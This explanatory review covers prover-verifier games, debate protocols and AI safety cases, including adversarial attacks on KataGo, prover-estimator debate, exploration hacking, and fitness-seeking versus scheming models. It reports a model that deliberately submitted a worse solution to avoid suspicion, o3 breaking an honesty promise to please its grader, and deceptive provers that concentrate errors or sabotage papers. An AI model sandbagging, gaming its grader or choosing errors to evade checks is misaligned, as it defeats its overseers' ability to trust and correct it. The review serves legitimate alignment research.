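| Defence | Earlier attacker wins | New or retrained attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against passing too early | 0% | 95.7% (4,096 visits) |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
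| More of the same training, to December 2023 | 0% | 91% (512 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 81% (512 visits) |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The 0% for May 2023 comes from 50 games, so by the $3/n$ rule, *this* attacker's win rate at that search setting is below about 6%. Wang and colleagues then trained the same attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games even though KataGo was searching more.

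The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. The new attacker won 81% of games after nine rounds of defence, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. Another attacker won 42% of games against an extensive search of 65,536 visits, but training it took about a quarter of the total compute used to train the defended program.

Exploiting a hole can take much less skill than finding it. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

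The ring attack also worked on a program with a different type of neural network, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A verifier that trains with only one prover may have similarly narrow experience. However, a judge of written arguments differs from a Go player in many ways, and the attackers could query KataGo's network as they planned their moves.

Three of the intermediate versions in the nine-round experiment looked unusually robust because the attackers trained against them won relatively few games. The final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think these versions were no more robust than the final one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

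## Does training find the strategies that the theorems assume?

A sound verifier can still be useless, because completeness guarantees only that an honest strategy exists, and the prover may never learn it. Similarly, theorems about prover-verifier games describe an equilibrium that training may never reach.

The effect of such a failure depends on whether the verifier is also trained. If the verifier is fixed and proven sound, a badly trained prover only causes it to reject true claims. If the verifier must also be trained, its soundness depends on that training, and a failure to learn can lead it to accept false claims.

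### Proving a greatest common divisor

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove to a fixed verifier, a simple program, that their answer was correct.

The proof uses Bézout's theorem, by which the greatest common divisor of $x_1$ and $x_2$ equals $a x_1 + b x_2$ for some integers $a$ and $b$. For 48 and 18, the answer is $6 = -1 \cdot 48 + 3 \cdot 18$. The prover sends the answer together with $a$ and $b$, and the verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide $-48 + 54 = 6$, so none can be larger than 6.

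A wrong answer has no valid proof, so the verifier's worst-case error is zero. For example, 3 divides both 48 and 18, but every combination of them is a multiple of 6, so none equals 3. An efficient honest strategy also exists, because an extension of Euclid's algorithm finds $a$ and $b$ quickly.

The models had between six and seven million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000. The table gives their results on 1,000 new pairs.

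| What the model trained on | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Answering correctly was much easier than proving the answer. On these figures, someone who asked the second model 1,000 questions would get 603 answers with valid proofs, all of them correct. They would have to discard the other 397, although 385 of those would also be right. A user of the first model would get 998 correct answers but couldn't tell which two were wrong.

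The third model did better because its training examples showed some of the steps of Euclid's algorithm before the final $a$ and $b$. Models trained this way also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the examples had shown, so they weren't just copying a procedure of fixed length. In a comparison of 68 number bases, models proved a few percentage points more answers when the base had more distinct prime factors. A completeness theorem doesn't cover these effects of training examples and number base.

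Amit and colleagues also prove that imitating honest proofs works under certain conditions. Let $A(\theta)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ reproduces an honest transcript. Suppose that:

- $A$ is concave, so it has no local maximum lower than the global one.
- Some $\theta^*$ of length less than $B_{\text{Norm}}$ has $A(\theta^*) \geq 1 - \varepsilon/2$.
- The model's log-probabilities change by at most $B_{\text{Lip}}$ for each unit of change in $\theta$.
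- The prover sends the verifier at most $C$ tokens.

Then the trained model convinces the verifier with an expected probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ after

$$N \geq \frac{4\,C^2\,B_{\text{Norm}}^2\,B_{\text{Lip}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

updates. Halving the length of the proof cuts this number to a quarter. However, the theorem assumes that good parameters exist and that nothing can trap training on the way to them. Neural networks don't generally satisfy the concavity condition.

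### Provers that are almost honest

If the model has no honest proofs to imitate, the trainer can reward it whenever the verifier accepts, but this requires a starting model that can already prove some answers. Amit and colleagues describe this method but don't test it, and they leave its convergence to future work.

The earlier calculations about rare flaws also apply to rare honest proofs. If a policy writes an honest proof once in a million attempts and the verifier rejects everything else, learning to write that proof takes as long as learning to exploit an equally rare flaw.

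A prover that has learned most of the honest strategy may still get almost no reward, because classical completeness covers only fully honest provers. The graph protocol uses twenty rounds to keep cheating provers from passing, but the repetition also makes a partly trained prover unlikely to pass. A prover that names the right graph 90% of the time passes all twenty rounds only 12% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time passes about once in 27,000 attempts.

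The trainer can avoid this problem by rewarding the prover for each round it wins and keeping the twenty-round test for actual use. This doesn't reduce safety, because the soundness theorem covers every prover, however it was trained. For the same reason, the trainer can also use hints, worked examples or an easier verifier during training. With a human or language-model judge that has no soundness theorem, each of these choices could affect which flaws the policy learns to exploit.

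### When the verifier has to learn too

Suppose a verifier and a prover both start untrained, and the prover answers questions at random. Its answers carry no information, so the verifier gains nothing by using them, and as long as the verifier ignores them, the prover gains nothing by improving them. Neither can do better by changing alone, so they are in equilibrium, even though a verifier that asked good questions and used the answers might be right far more often.

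The theorem by Hammond and Adam-Day concerns verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria, in which the verifier chooses its strategy expecting the prover to adapt. The useless equilibrium isn't of this kind, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't anticipate how the prover will adapt. Random variation can move the two players away from that equilibrium, but progress may be slow at first.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on two tasks. In the first, a verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. The verifier's network was too small to tell some of the pairs apart on its own. A good strategy for the verifier is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

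The verifier learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly when it could question one prover over several rounds. Its performance didn't improve with three other protocols. One of these allowed the prover only a single message, so the verifier couldn't ask anything. The other two used a second prover, which either debated the first or answered the verifier's questions separately.

In theory, questioning two separate provers is the most powerful of these protocols. It covers NEXP, a class of problems that contains PSPACE. The verifier could also have ignored one prover and used the strategy that worked with the other, but training didn't find this solution. Even with one prover, accuracy jumped only once the dataset reached about 10,000 pairs.

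The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Half the programs were correct solutions written by people. The others were copies in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, with a median change of seven characters. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned each model on the conversations that had earned it a reward.

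Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, about 11%, came from questioning one prover or two separate ones. Consistent failures were measured by running ten conversations about each test program and counting the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols produced considerably fewer of these failures than training the verifier alone, and questioning two separate provers produced the fewest.

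This count reliably detects only programs that the verifier misjudges almost every time. If the verifier misjudges a program 80% of the time, it gets all ten conversations wrong only 11% of the time. The count also depends on the provers that training produced, so it doesn't measure the worst-case error.

In the debate protocol, the verifier came to reject most programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that arguing for rejection is easier, since one debater only has to point to a single bug while the other has to defend every line. Training then made the bias worse because it used only conversations in which the verifier had been right, and when a verifier rejects nearly everything, most of those conversations end in rejection.

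A change to the training procedure replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct one in 80% of conversations at first, falling gradually to none. Under every protocol, this reduced the number of programs that the verifier always misjudged, especially in debate. The rules of the game didn't change, so its equilibria can't explain the difference.

These results show that a verifier can learn to benefit from an untrusted prover, but they don't show whether either model came close to the equilibrium in the theorem.

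### Prover-estimator debate

In a recursive debate, one AI system breaks its argument into smaller claims and an opponent chooses which one to challenge, until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. A known weakness of this method is the obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. It can divide the possible factors into 100 ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. A fast test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the 100 claims must be false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find a factor, so the opponent can't tell which claim to challenge.

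*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent into an estimator, which gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward if it is right. In the example, the estimator can give every claim a probability of 99%. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only one percentage point.

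Theorem 6.2 is the main result for training. In every approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to its strategy first, the prover's answer is correct with probability greater than $1 - 4\epsilon$. The theorem mainly requires that some available prover can answer all the smaller questions correctly and that small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the conclusion much.

The approximation must be very close. For a question of $n$ bits, both players must be within $\epsilon/2n$ of their best payoff, where payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a question of 1,000 bits, about the length of a long sentence, that margin is five millionths. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only about $1/n$, or 0.001 in this example, so training may have to detect very small differences, as it does with rational proofs.

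The proof also shows that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to find it. It constructs the estimator step by step, each time correcting an error that the prover could detect. The number of steps is limited, so the finished estimator needs only polynomially more computing power than the prover. But each correction requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run". A real training run would have to find a good estimator from the judge's verdicts alone.

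They suggest that a developer could tell from the prover's average payoff whether training had succeeded, since the payoff falls below a known threshold if it hasn't. This works only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a dishonest prover could also earn a high payoff against a poorly trained estimator.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game. The questions were multiple-choice, about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in two others. Commercial language models replaced the human judge.

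In the main experiment, training lasted up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned from the judge's verdicts in every iteration, and the prover learned in every fifth, using GRPO with a KL penalty. This schedule fits Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model barely changed during training. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

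Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that the theorem's incentives don't turn into something that gradient descent can learn. They say it isn't merely a result of small models or of how they implemented the protocol. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

Guan and Hou describe the models as converging to degenerate strategies, but the prover's KL divergence stayed flat, which means the prover barely changed. They note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates in the main experiment, compared with 500 in Egashira and colleagues' runs.

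The theorem's conditions didn't hold either, because the prover couldn't break claims down coherently and the rewards were only weakly correlated with correctness. The experiment therefore can't show that good incentives fail when those conditions are met.

Guan and Hou also say that small models, shallow debates and a lack of direct training in how to break down claims probably contributed to the poor results. These limitations are mostly matters of scale and implementation. Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

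The planned follow-up would be a better test. It would first make the judge reliable and select coherent sets of smaller claims, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, before both models learn together. If a capable prover still learned nothing under those conditions, the case for a structural failure would be much stronger. So far, the experiment shows that giving small models the right kind of reward wasn't enough.

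### The argument for a global equilibrium

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on this kind of training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one is for an AI research assistant trained through debate, in a setting where a few mistakes do little harm.

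A central claim in the sketch is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. The argument goes as follows:

1. An equilibrium exists that models with realistic computing power can play.
2. Training has converged to a local equilibrium, where small changes to either model bring no gain.
3. This local equilibrium is also a global one, provided that training didn't overlook a much better strategy.
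4. The models didn't leave any strategy with a high reward untried.

A mathematical proof would show that the equilibrium exists. To judge whether training has converged, Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training and check that the outputs seem roughly reasonable. But rewards can also level off because a policy hasn't yet found a better strategy, as in the earlier example with two responses.

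The third step is the weakest. Buhl and colleagues note that if a game is small enough to write out as a table, an equilibrium can be computed in time linear in the table's size. They acknowledge that debate isn't such a game; a table of all possible arguments would be too large to write out. They add that a model may know things through heuristics that it can't easily turn into step-by-step arguments, which could make the equilibrium slow to reach.

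In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids high-reward strategies. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues consider this the main danger, but they call that judgement "mostly a hunch" and offer no evidence for it. They also have no good evidence against a simpler failure, in which gradient descent gets stuck at a poor local optimum.

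Getting stuck in training is a simpler failure than holding back on purpose, and it deserves at least as much attention. Some Go attackers seem to have got stuck, and nobody suspects them of holding back. A critic that got stuck in a debate would leave some false arguments unanswered, and training would then reward the prover for making them.

### Exploration guarantees

The fourth step requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models aren't missing out on high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. They offer six early ideas:

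- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much the trained model should have been able to discover.
- Use a formal explanation of the model's internal workings to judge whether it stopped improving because it reached equilibrium or because it didn't explore enough.
- Analyse how the model responds to small changes, to find out whether some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.
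- Study models that deliberately hack their exploration, to learn which countermeasures work.
- Freeze the prover and continue training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this counts as evidence against exploration hacking.

Several of these tests would be better at detecting a failure than at ruling one out. If the best of 1,000 answers from a trusted model regularly earns more than the trained policy, training has missed a strategy. But if the trusted model uses that strategy very rarely, the 1,000 answers will probably not include it.

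Further training against a frozen opponent can also give false reassurance, because it may get stuck too. It most directly tests whether the estimator had an easy improvement left.

Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration is useful only if the reward is correct. If a policy has tried every high-reward strategy against a flawed judge, it has also tried the ones that exploit the flaw. A developer therefore can't rely on an exploration guarantee and also hope that the policy never found the judge's rare flaws.

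They say they don't yet know how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee, and they call this a major gap in the safety case. They are still optimistic, because whether a model is missing out on reward is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming.

Later work has filled in parts of the argument. When Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch, the protocol behind it was still unpublished. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved that an efficient estimator exists, but not that training can find it. Jang, Falck and colleagues also studied exploration hacking directly in 2026.

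## Should a verifier be built for the worst prover or for the likely one?

A developer without an exploration guarantee doesn't know which strategies training missed, but still has to decide what the verifier must withstand. The developer can assume the worst plausible prover, or estimate which prover training will probably produce and build a verifier good enough for that one.

### Different reasons for assuming the worst

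People assume the worst case for several reasons and often confuse them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates these reasons because each calls for a different reply to the objection that a failure is far-fetched.

A verifier sometimes faces an opponent. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden problems, the AI will probably find a problem that they miss. The rarity of disastrous actions is then no protection, because the AI is looking for them.

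In other cases nothing works against the developer, but most of the policies that gradient descent might find are deceptive, so the developer will probably get a deceptive one. If half of them were honest, the developer would have an even chance of getting an honest one.

Some reasons to plan for a bad case concern where to direct effort rather than how likely the case is. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. Researchers who think a disaster is unlikely may still work on the bad scenarios because their work makes more difference there. In Shlegeris's example, the chance $P$ of success is a logistic function of progress, so a little extra progress raises $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$, which is about 25 times as large at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

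There may also be many unlikely ways to fail. With 100 independent ones, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 63%. And people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans.

Shlegeris points out that gradient descent isn't trying to harm anyone. If a few of the policies it could find would get through training and then do harm, the risk depends on how common those policies are. But once training has produced a prover that searches for flaws in its verifier, a single flaw is enough for it to fool the verifier, however rare that flaw is.

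Suppose a verifier has 100 flaws, and an ordinary prover hits each one by chance once in a million outputs. If the developer repairs half of them, the rate at which that prover fools the verifier falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. A prover that searches for flaws and can find any of them fools the verifier every time, before and after the repair.

The chance of getting a prover that deceives its verifier on purpose is therefore roughly the chance that training produces a prover that searches for flaws, multiplied by the chance that such a prover finds one. People who want to build for the likely prover mostly argue that the first number is small, while people who want to build for the worst one mostly argue that the second is close to 1. Both could be right. If training has a 1% chance of producing a prover that searches for flaws, and such a prover always finds one, the chance of deliberate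 deception is about 1%.

### The case for the worst prover

Nobody can say in advance which policy training will find. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) observes that most methods for preventing strategic deception depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how this changes as the networks grow. He looks instead for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in deception.

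One of Christiano's examples is a system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system picks the plan that would get the best rating. If the system understands the world better than the people do, it might find a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and makes them show pleasing but false footage. Christiano thinks this is likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He still rejects the method, because the story is consistent with everything he knows.

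This standard is milder than soundness, which covers even provers that no computer could run. Christiano drops stories that turn out to be impossible, such as one in which a model simulates the world in atomic detail, including the computer that runs the simulation. (A less extreme version of that story survived.)

The best reply is that the task may be impossible. Christiano himself put the chance of finding a method that appears to work at 25–50%, and thought there was about an even chance that theory would bring no big insights. He also admitted that "plausible story" is imprecise. But he expected that even a failed search would identify simple cases in which deception is hard to avoid, and a developer could test for those.

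A second argument is that stronger models search better. People have already used AI models to find bugs in Lean's kernel. A developer can use the same models to search the verifier for bugs first, with as many attempts as the budget allows. This reply works well for a small program, where each repair removes a bug permanently. It is weaker for a human judge, because nobody can repair a person in the same way and the developer has to find every flaw that the prover could find.

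The number of attempts also grows with use, so a lie that fools the verifier but was too rare to appear in training may still come up among a billion answers. Ordinary use doesn't reinforce such a lie unless the developer trains on the conversation, and a few false answers among a billion may do little damage. But users can search for prompts that produce these lies and share them, much as a Go expert learned to beat KataGo by studying an attacker's games.

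The most serious argument is that a model that wants to deceive can be honest on every claim that somebody is likely to check, so its record would show no sign of deception. This is a lot to assume, because the model must both have that aim and be able to tell which claims matter. There are hints of that ability. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

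### The case for the likely prover

For any human or language-model judge, the worst-case error may be close to 1. If so, no judge can meet a worst-case standard, and the standard gives no guidance on which judge to use. A judge that a child could fool would score about the same as one that takes months of computing to fool.

In the comments on Shlegeris's essay, one commenter expects that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, since no learning method predicts well in every possible world. Another replies that low regret is still a sensible goal in the worst case. Regret is the gap between what a system achieves and what the best available alternative would have achieved, so it can be small even when the task is hopeless. A third suggestion is to measure a high percentile instead of the maximum, as engineers do with website response times.

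The developer could measure the least effort needed to attack a verifier successfully. This still assumes an opponent, but it separates good verifiers from bad ones. It only works if the attackers are as good as the prover will be, and some of the attackers in the Go experiments got stuck.

Trained policies also inherit habits from human-written text. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggest that during reinforcement learning, many current models never try various tricks that would have earned them more reward. Such models behave more like the pretrained model than like reward-maximisers. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this influence to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. The inherited habits protect the verifier only if they are honest, and the same condition applies to the bounds for provers that stay near their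 starting model.

A third argument is that a trained policy may not have reward as its goal. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce one.

Turner imagines a robot that learns to put away trash while a person presses a button to reward it. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it. While the robot is tidying up, those computations are about trash and bins, not the button. When the robot later understands what the button does, it has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about reward.

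Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as for reward itself, in reply to the objection that training selects policies for high reward. A robot rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object around could equally well learn to seek red objects. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that care mainly about doing so. Some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that these theorems don't apply here, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

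Turner later limited the argument to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. GRPO is one of these, so the argument still covers a lot. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also said he had not yet analysed a problem specific to language models. A language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so it may think about its grader from the first step, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

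Even if Turner is right, a verifier can still fail. The models that learned to write "python" in their wrong answers didn't need any interest in reward, because training reinforced a habit that the checker accepted. Turner's argument is a reason to think provers are less likely to search for flaws, but it doesn't show that training is less likely to reinforce the use of a flaw the policy comes across.

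### Do trained models pursue reward?

Behaviour in training can't settle the question. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of model that could all earn close to the maximum reward:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being the model that training selects.
- A *schemer* wants something else, such as power after deployment, and earns reward in order to get there.
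- A *kludge* has many separate drives and habits that together happen to earn a high reward.

They give reasons for and against each. For instance, far more long-term goals lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking, but a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal, and training may favour a model that skips this step. A kludge lacks suitable habits for new situations, so a model that aims directly at reward would do better there. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

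Højmark and colleagues measured one part of this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents that implied opposite things about what its grader rewards, then comparing how the copies behaved. If beliefs about the grader don't affect the model's behaviour, the two copies should act alike. They instilled these beliefs through training because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

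They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
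| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The trend also appeared, though it was weaker, in an average over 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described preferences such as one style of loop over another. The models increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap changed little. Deliberately training a different model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

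This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model attend to its grader, but the o3 versions had received no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The promise test also doesn't contradict Turner directly, because the grader rewarded completing the task, and Turner's reward optimizer would take the reward without completing it. One transcript comes closer, in which a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues say they picked their transcripts to illustrate the point.

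The finding weakens the argument from rare flaws in a verifier, because a model that acts on its beliefs about the verifier doesn't have to find a flaw by chance. If it has read that the verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word, it may use that word on its first attempt.

The same finding is somewhat reassuring, because the late model was mostly honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, and that fitness-seekers are in many ways safer than schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that could tell some of these models apart, in which the developer credibly offers a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants reward accepts, even if it knows the developer will then try to train the behaviour out, while one that wants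 to survive into deployment declines to avoid detection. Declining therefore does not show that a model is honest.

### Low-stakes decisions

How much this choice matters depends on whether one error can do great harm. In Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), a setting is *low-stakes* if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a long time. The developer can then keep retraining the model on the decisions that come up, and correct bad behaviour before it does serious damage.

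The formal version has a model make $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the model outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as intended from then on. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that a single output can make to this value, and let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the developer can train on the latest data. The goal is to lose no more than

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

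compared with a model that always behaves as intended.

With $k = 100$ and a million decisions, the bound is $100{,}000\rho$, ignoring constant factors. This equals the loss if a tenth of the decisions went as badly as possible. With 100 million decisions, the bound is $1{,}000{,}000\rho$, which equals the loss if only 1% went that badly. The average loss shrinks because the model keeps learning. But if $\rho$ is everything of value, the bound gives no protection, because a single decision can lose it all.

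Like the theorem about imitating honest proofs, the proof that gradient descent meets such a bound relies on a convexity condition that neural networks don't satisfy. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for neural networks in practice if a well-behaved model is easy to find.

The bound also assumes a perfect training objective. Buhl and colleagues add a term for a verifier that makes mistakes. If training leaves the model wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, the bound becomes

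$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T).$$

Retraining doesn't shrink the second term, because the verifier accepts those errors. With $\varepsilon' = 1/10{,}000$, this term adds $100\rho$ over a million decisions. It overtakes the learning term only after $(k/\varepsilon')^2$ decisions, which is a trillion when $k = 100$.

A regret bound limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible* points out that if a model's regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. In that case, asking it the same question many times and taking the majority answer would not help.

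Christiano adds that low stakes don't guarantee safety. In a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps, AI systems could still make things steadily worse if people don't understand any of the steps.

### A hundred errors in a million decisions

At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a million decisions contain 100 errors on average. If each error costs $50 to fix and nothing worse can happen, the expected cost is $5,000, whether the errors are random or a deceptive prover has chosen them.

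Now suppose some of the decisions are critical, meaning an error in one would be a disaster. Scattered errors fall on critical decisions in proportion to how many there are, but a prover that can recognise these decisions can concentrate its errors on them.

| Critical decisions in a million | Expected disasters, errors scattered | Disasters, 100 errors chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10 |
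| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 |

If only ten decisions are critical, a developer might accept scattered errors, since the chance of any disaster is about 0.1%. The same error rate would be intolerable if the prover chose the errors. Chosen errors are tolerable only if the 100 most harmful errors available would together do acceptable damage. In practice, errors may be neither scattered nor chosen by the prover. For example, if a judge misreads one type of contract clause, nobody chose the errors, but they all affect the same clients.

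Buhl and colleagues plan for an AI research assistant that chooses its errors. They bound how often the assistant is wrong and assume that each error has the worst possible outcome, because nobody can tell where the human judges will fail. Their safety case relies on limiting what the errors can achieve. The assistant works in an offline datacentre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. If sabotaging a paper takes at least $Z$ bad actions, the developer has to show that the assistant won't take that many in one run.

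Suppose a million actions are divided into 100 runs of 10,000 each, and $Z = 10$. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, each run has one error on average. If the errors are independent, a run has ten or more with a probability of about one in nine million, so the chance that any of the 100 runs is sabotaged is about 1 in 90,000. But the assistant could also make ten errors in each of ten runs and none in the other 90. Ten papers would then be false at the same overall error rate.

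Resetting the datacentre doesn't rule this out. The assistant needs no memory of earlier runs if it follows a fixed rule, such as sabotaging every paper on one topic. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors in each run, or at least on each kind of task. By the $3/n$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate on one topic is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without an error. Doing this for 100 topics takes three million trials, and the prover may divide the tasks differently from the developer.

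Buhl and colleagues say their safety case fails when a single error can be disastrous, because retraining comes too late. They suggest running debates about possible actions before the model carries one out. They also hope that human judges make fewer mistakes when the consequences are more severe. If so, the remaining errors would do less harm than errors that occurred regardless of severity. This seems reasonable for honest mistakes, but a deceptive prover would look for the severe cases where judges still err.

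### Irreversible mistakes

Trial and error is a poor way to learn about mistakes that nobody can undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most regret bounds quietly assume that such mistakes can't happen. In their model, an agent chooses an action $y_t$ for each input $x_t$, and $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that this action avoids catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product

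$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If every decision carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the product is 37% after 10,000 decisions and about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ after a million.

The agent can ask a mentor, such as a human expert, what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the class that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to, the agent's added risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help both fall to zero as the number of decisions grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to settings where each action changes the agent's next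 situation. There, the total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

Both results require that advice carry over between similar situations. In the 2024 model, if the agent faces input $x$ and takes the mentor's action for a similar input $x'$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$ for some constant $L$. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but there must be some way of describing the inputs that makes this condition hold.

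The guarantee also holds only if the agent runs the algorithm, which asks a mentor for help with unfamiliar inputs. A deceptive model could treat an unfamiliar input as familiar and never ask, so a separate program that the model can't influence would have to decide when to call the mentor.
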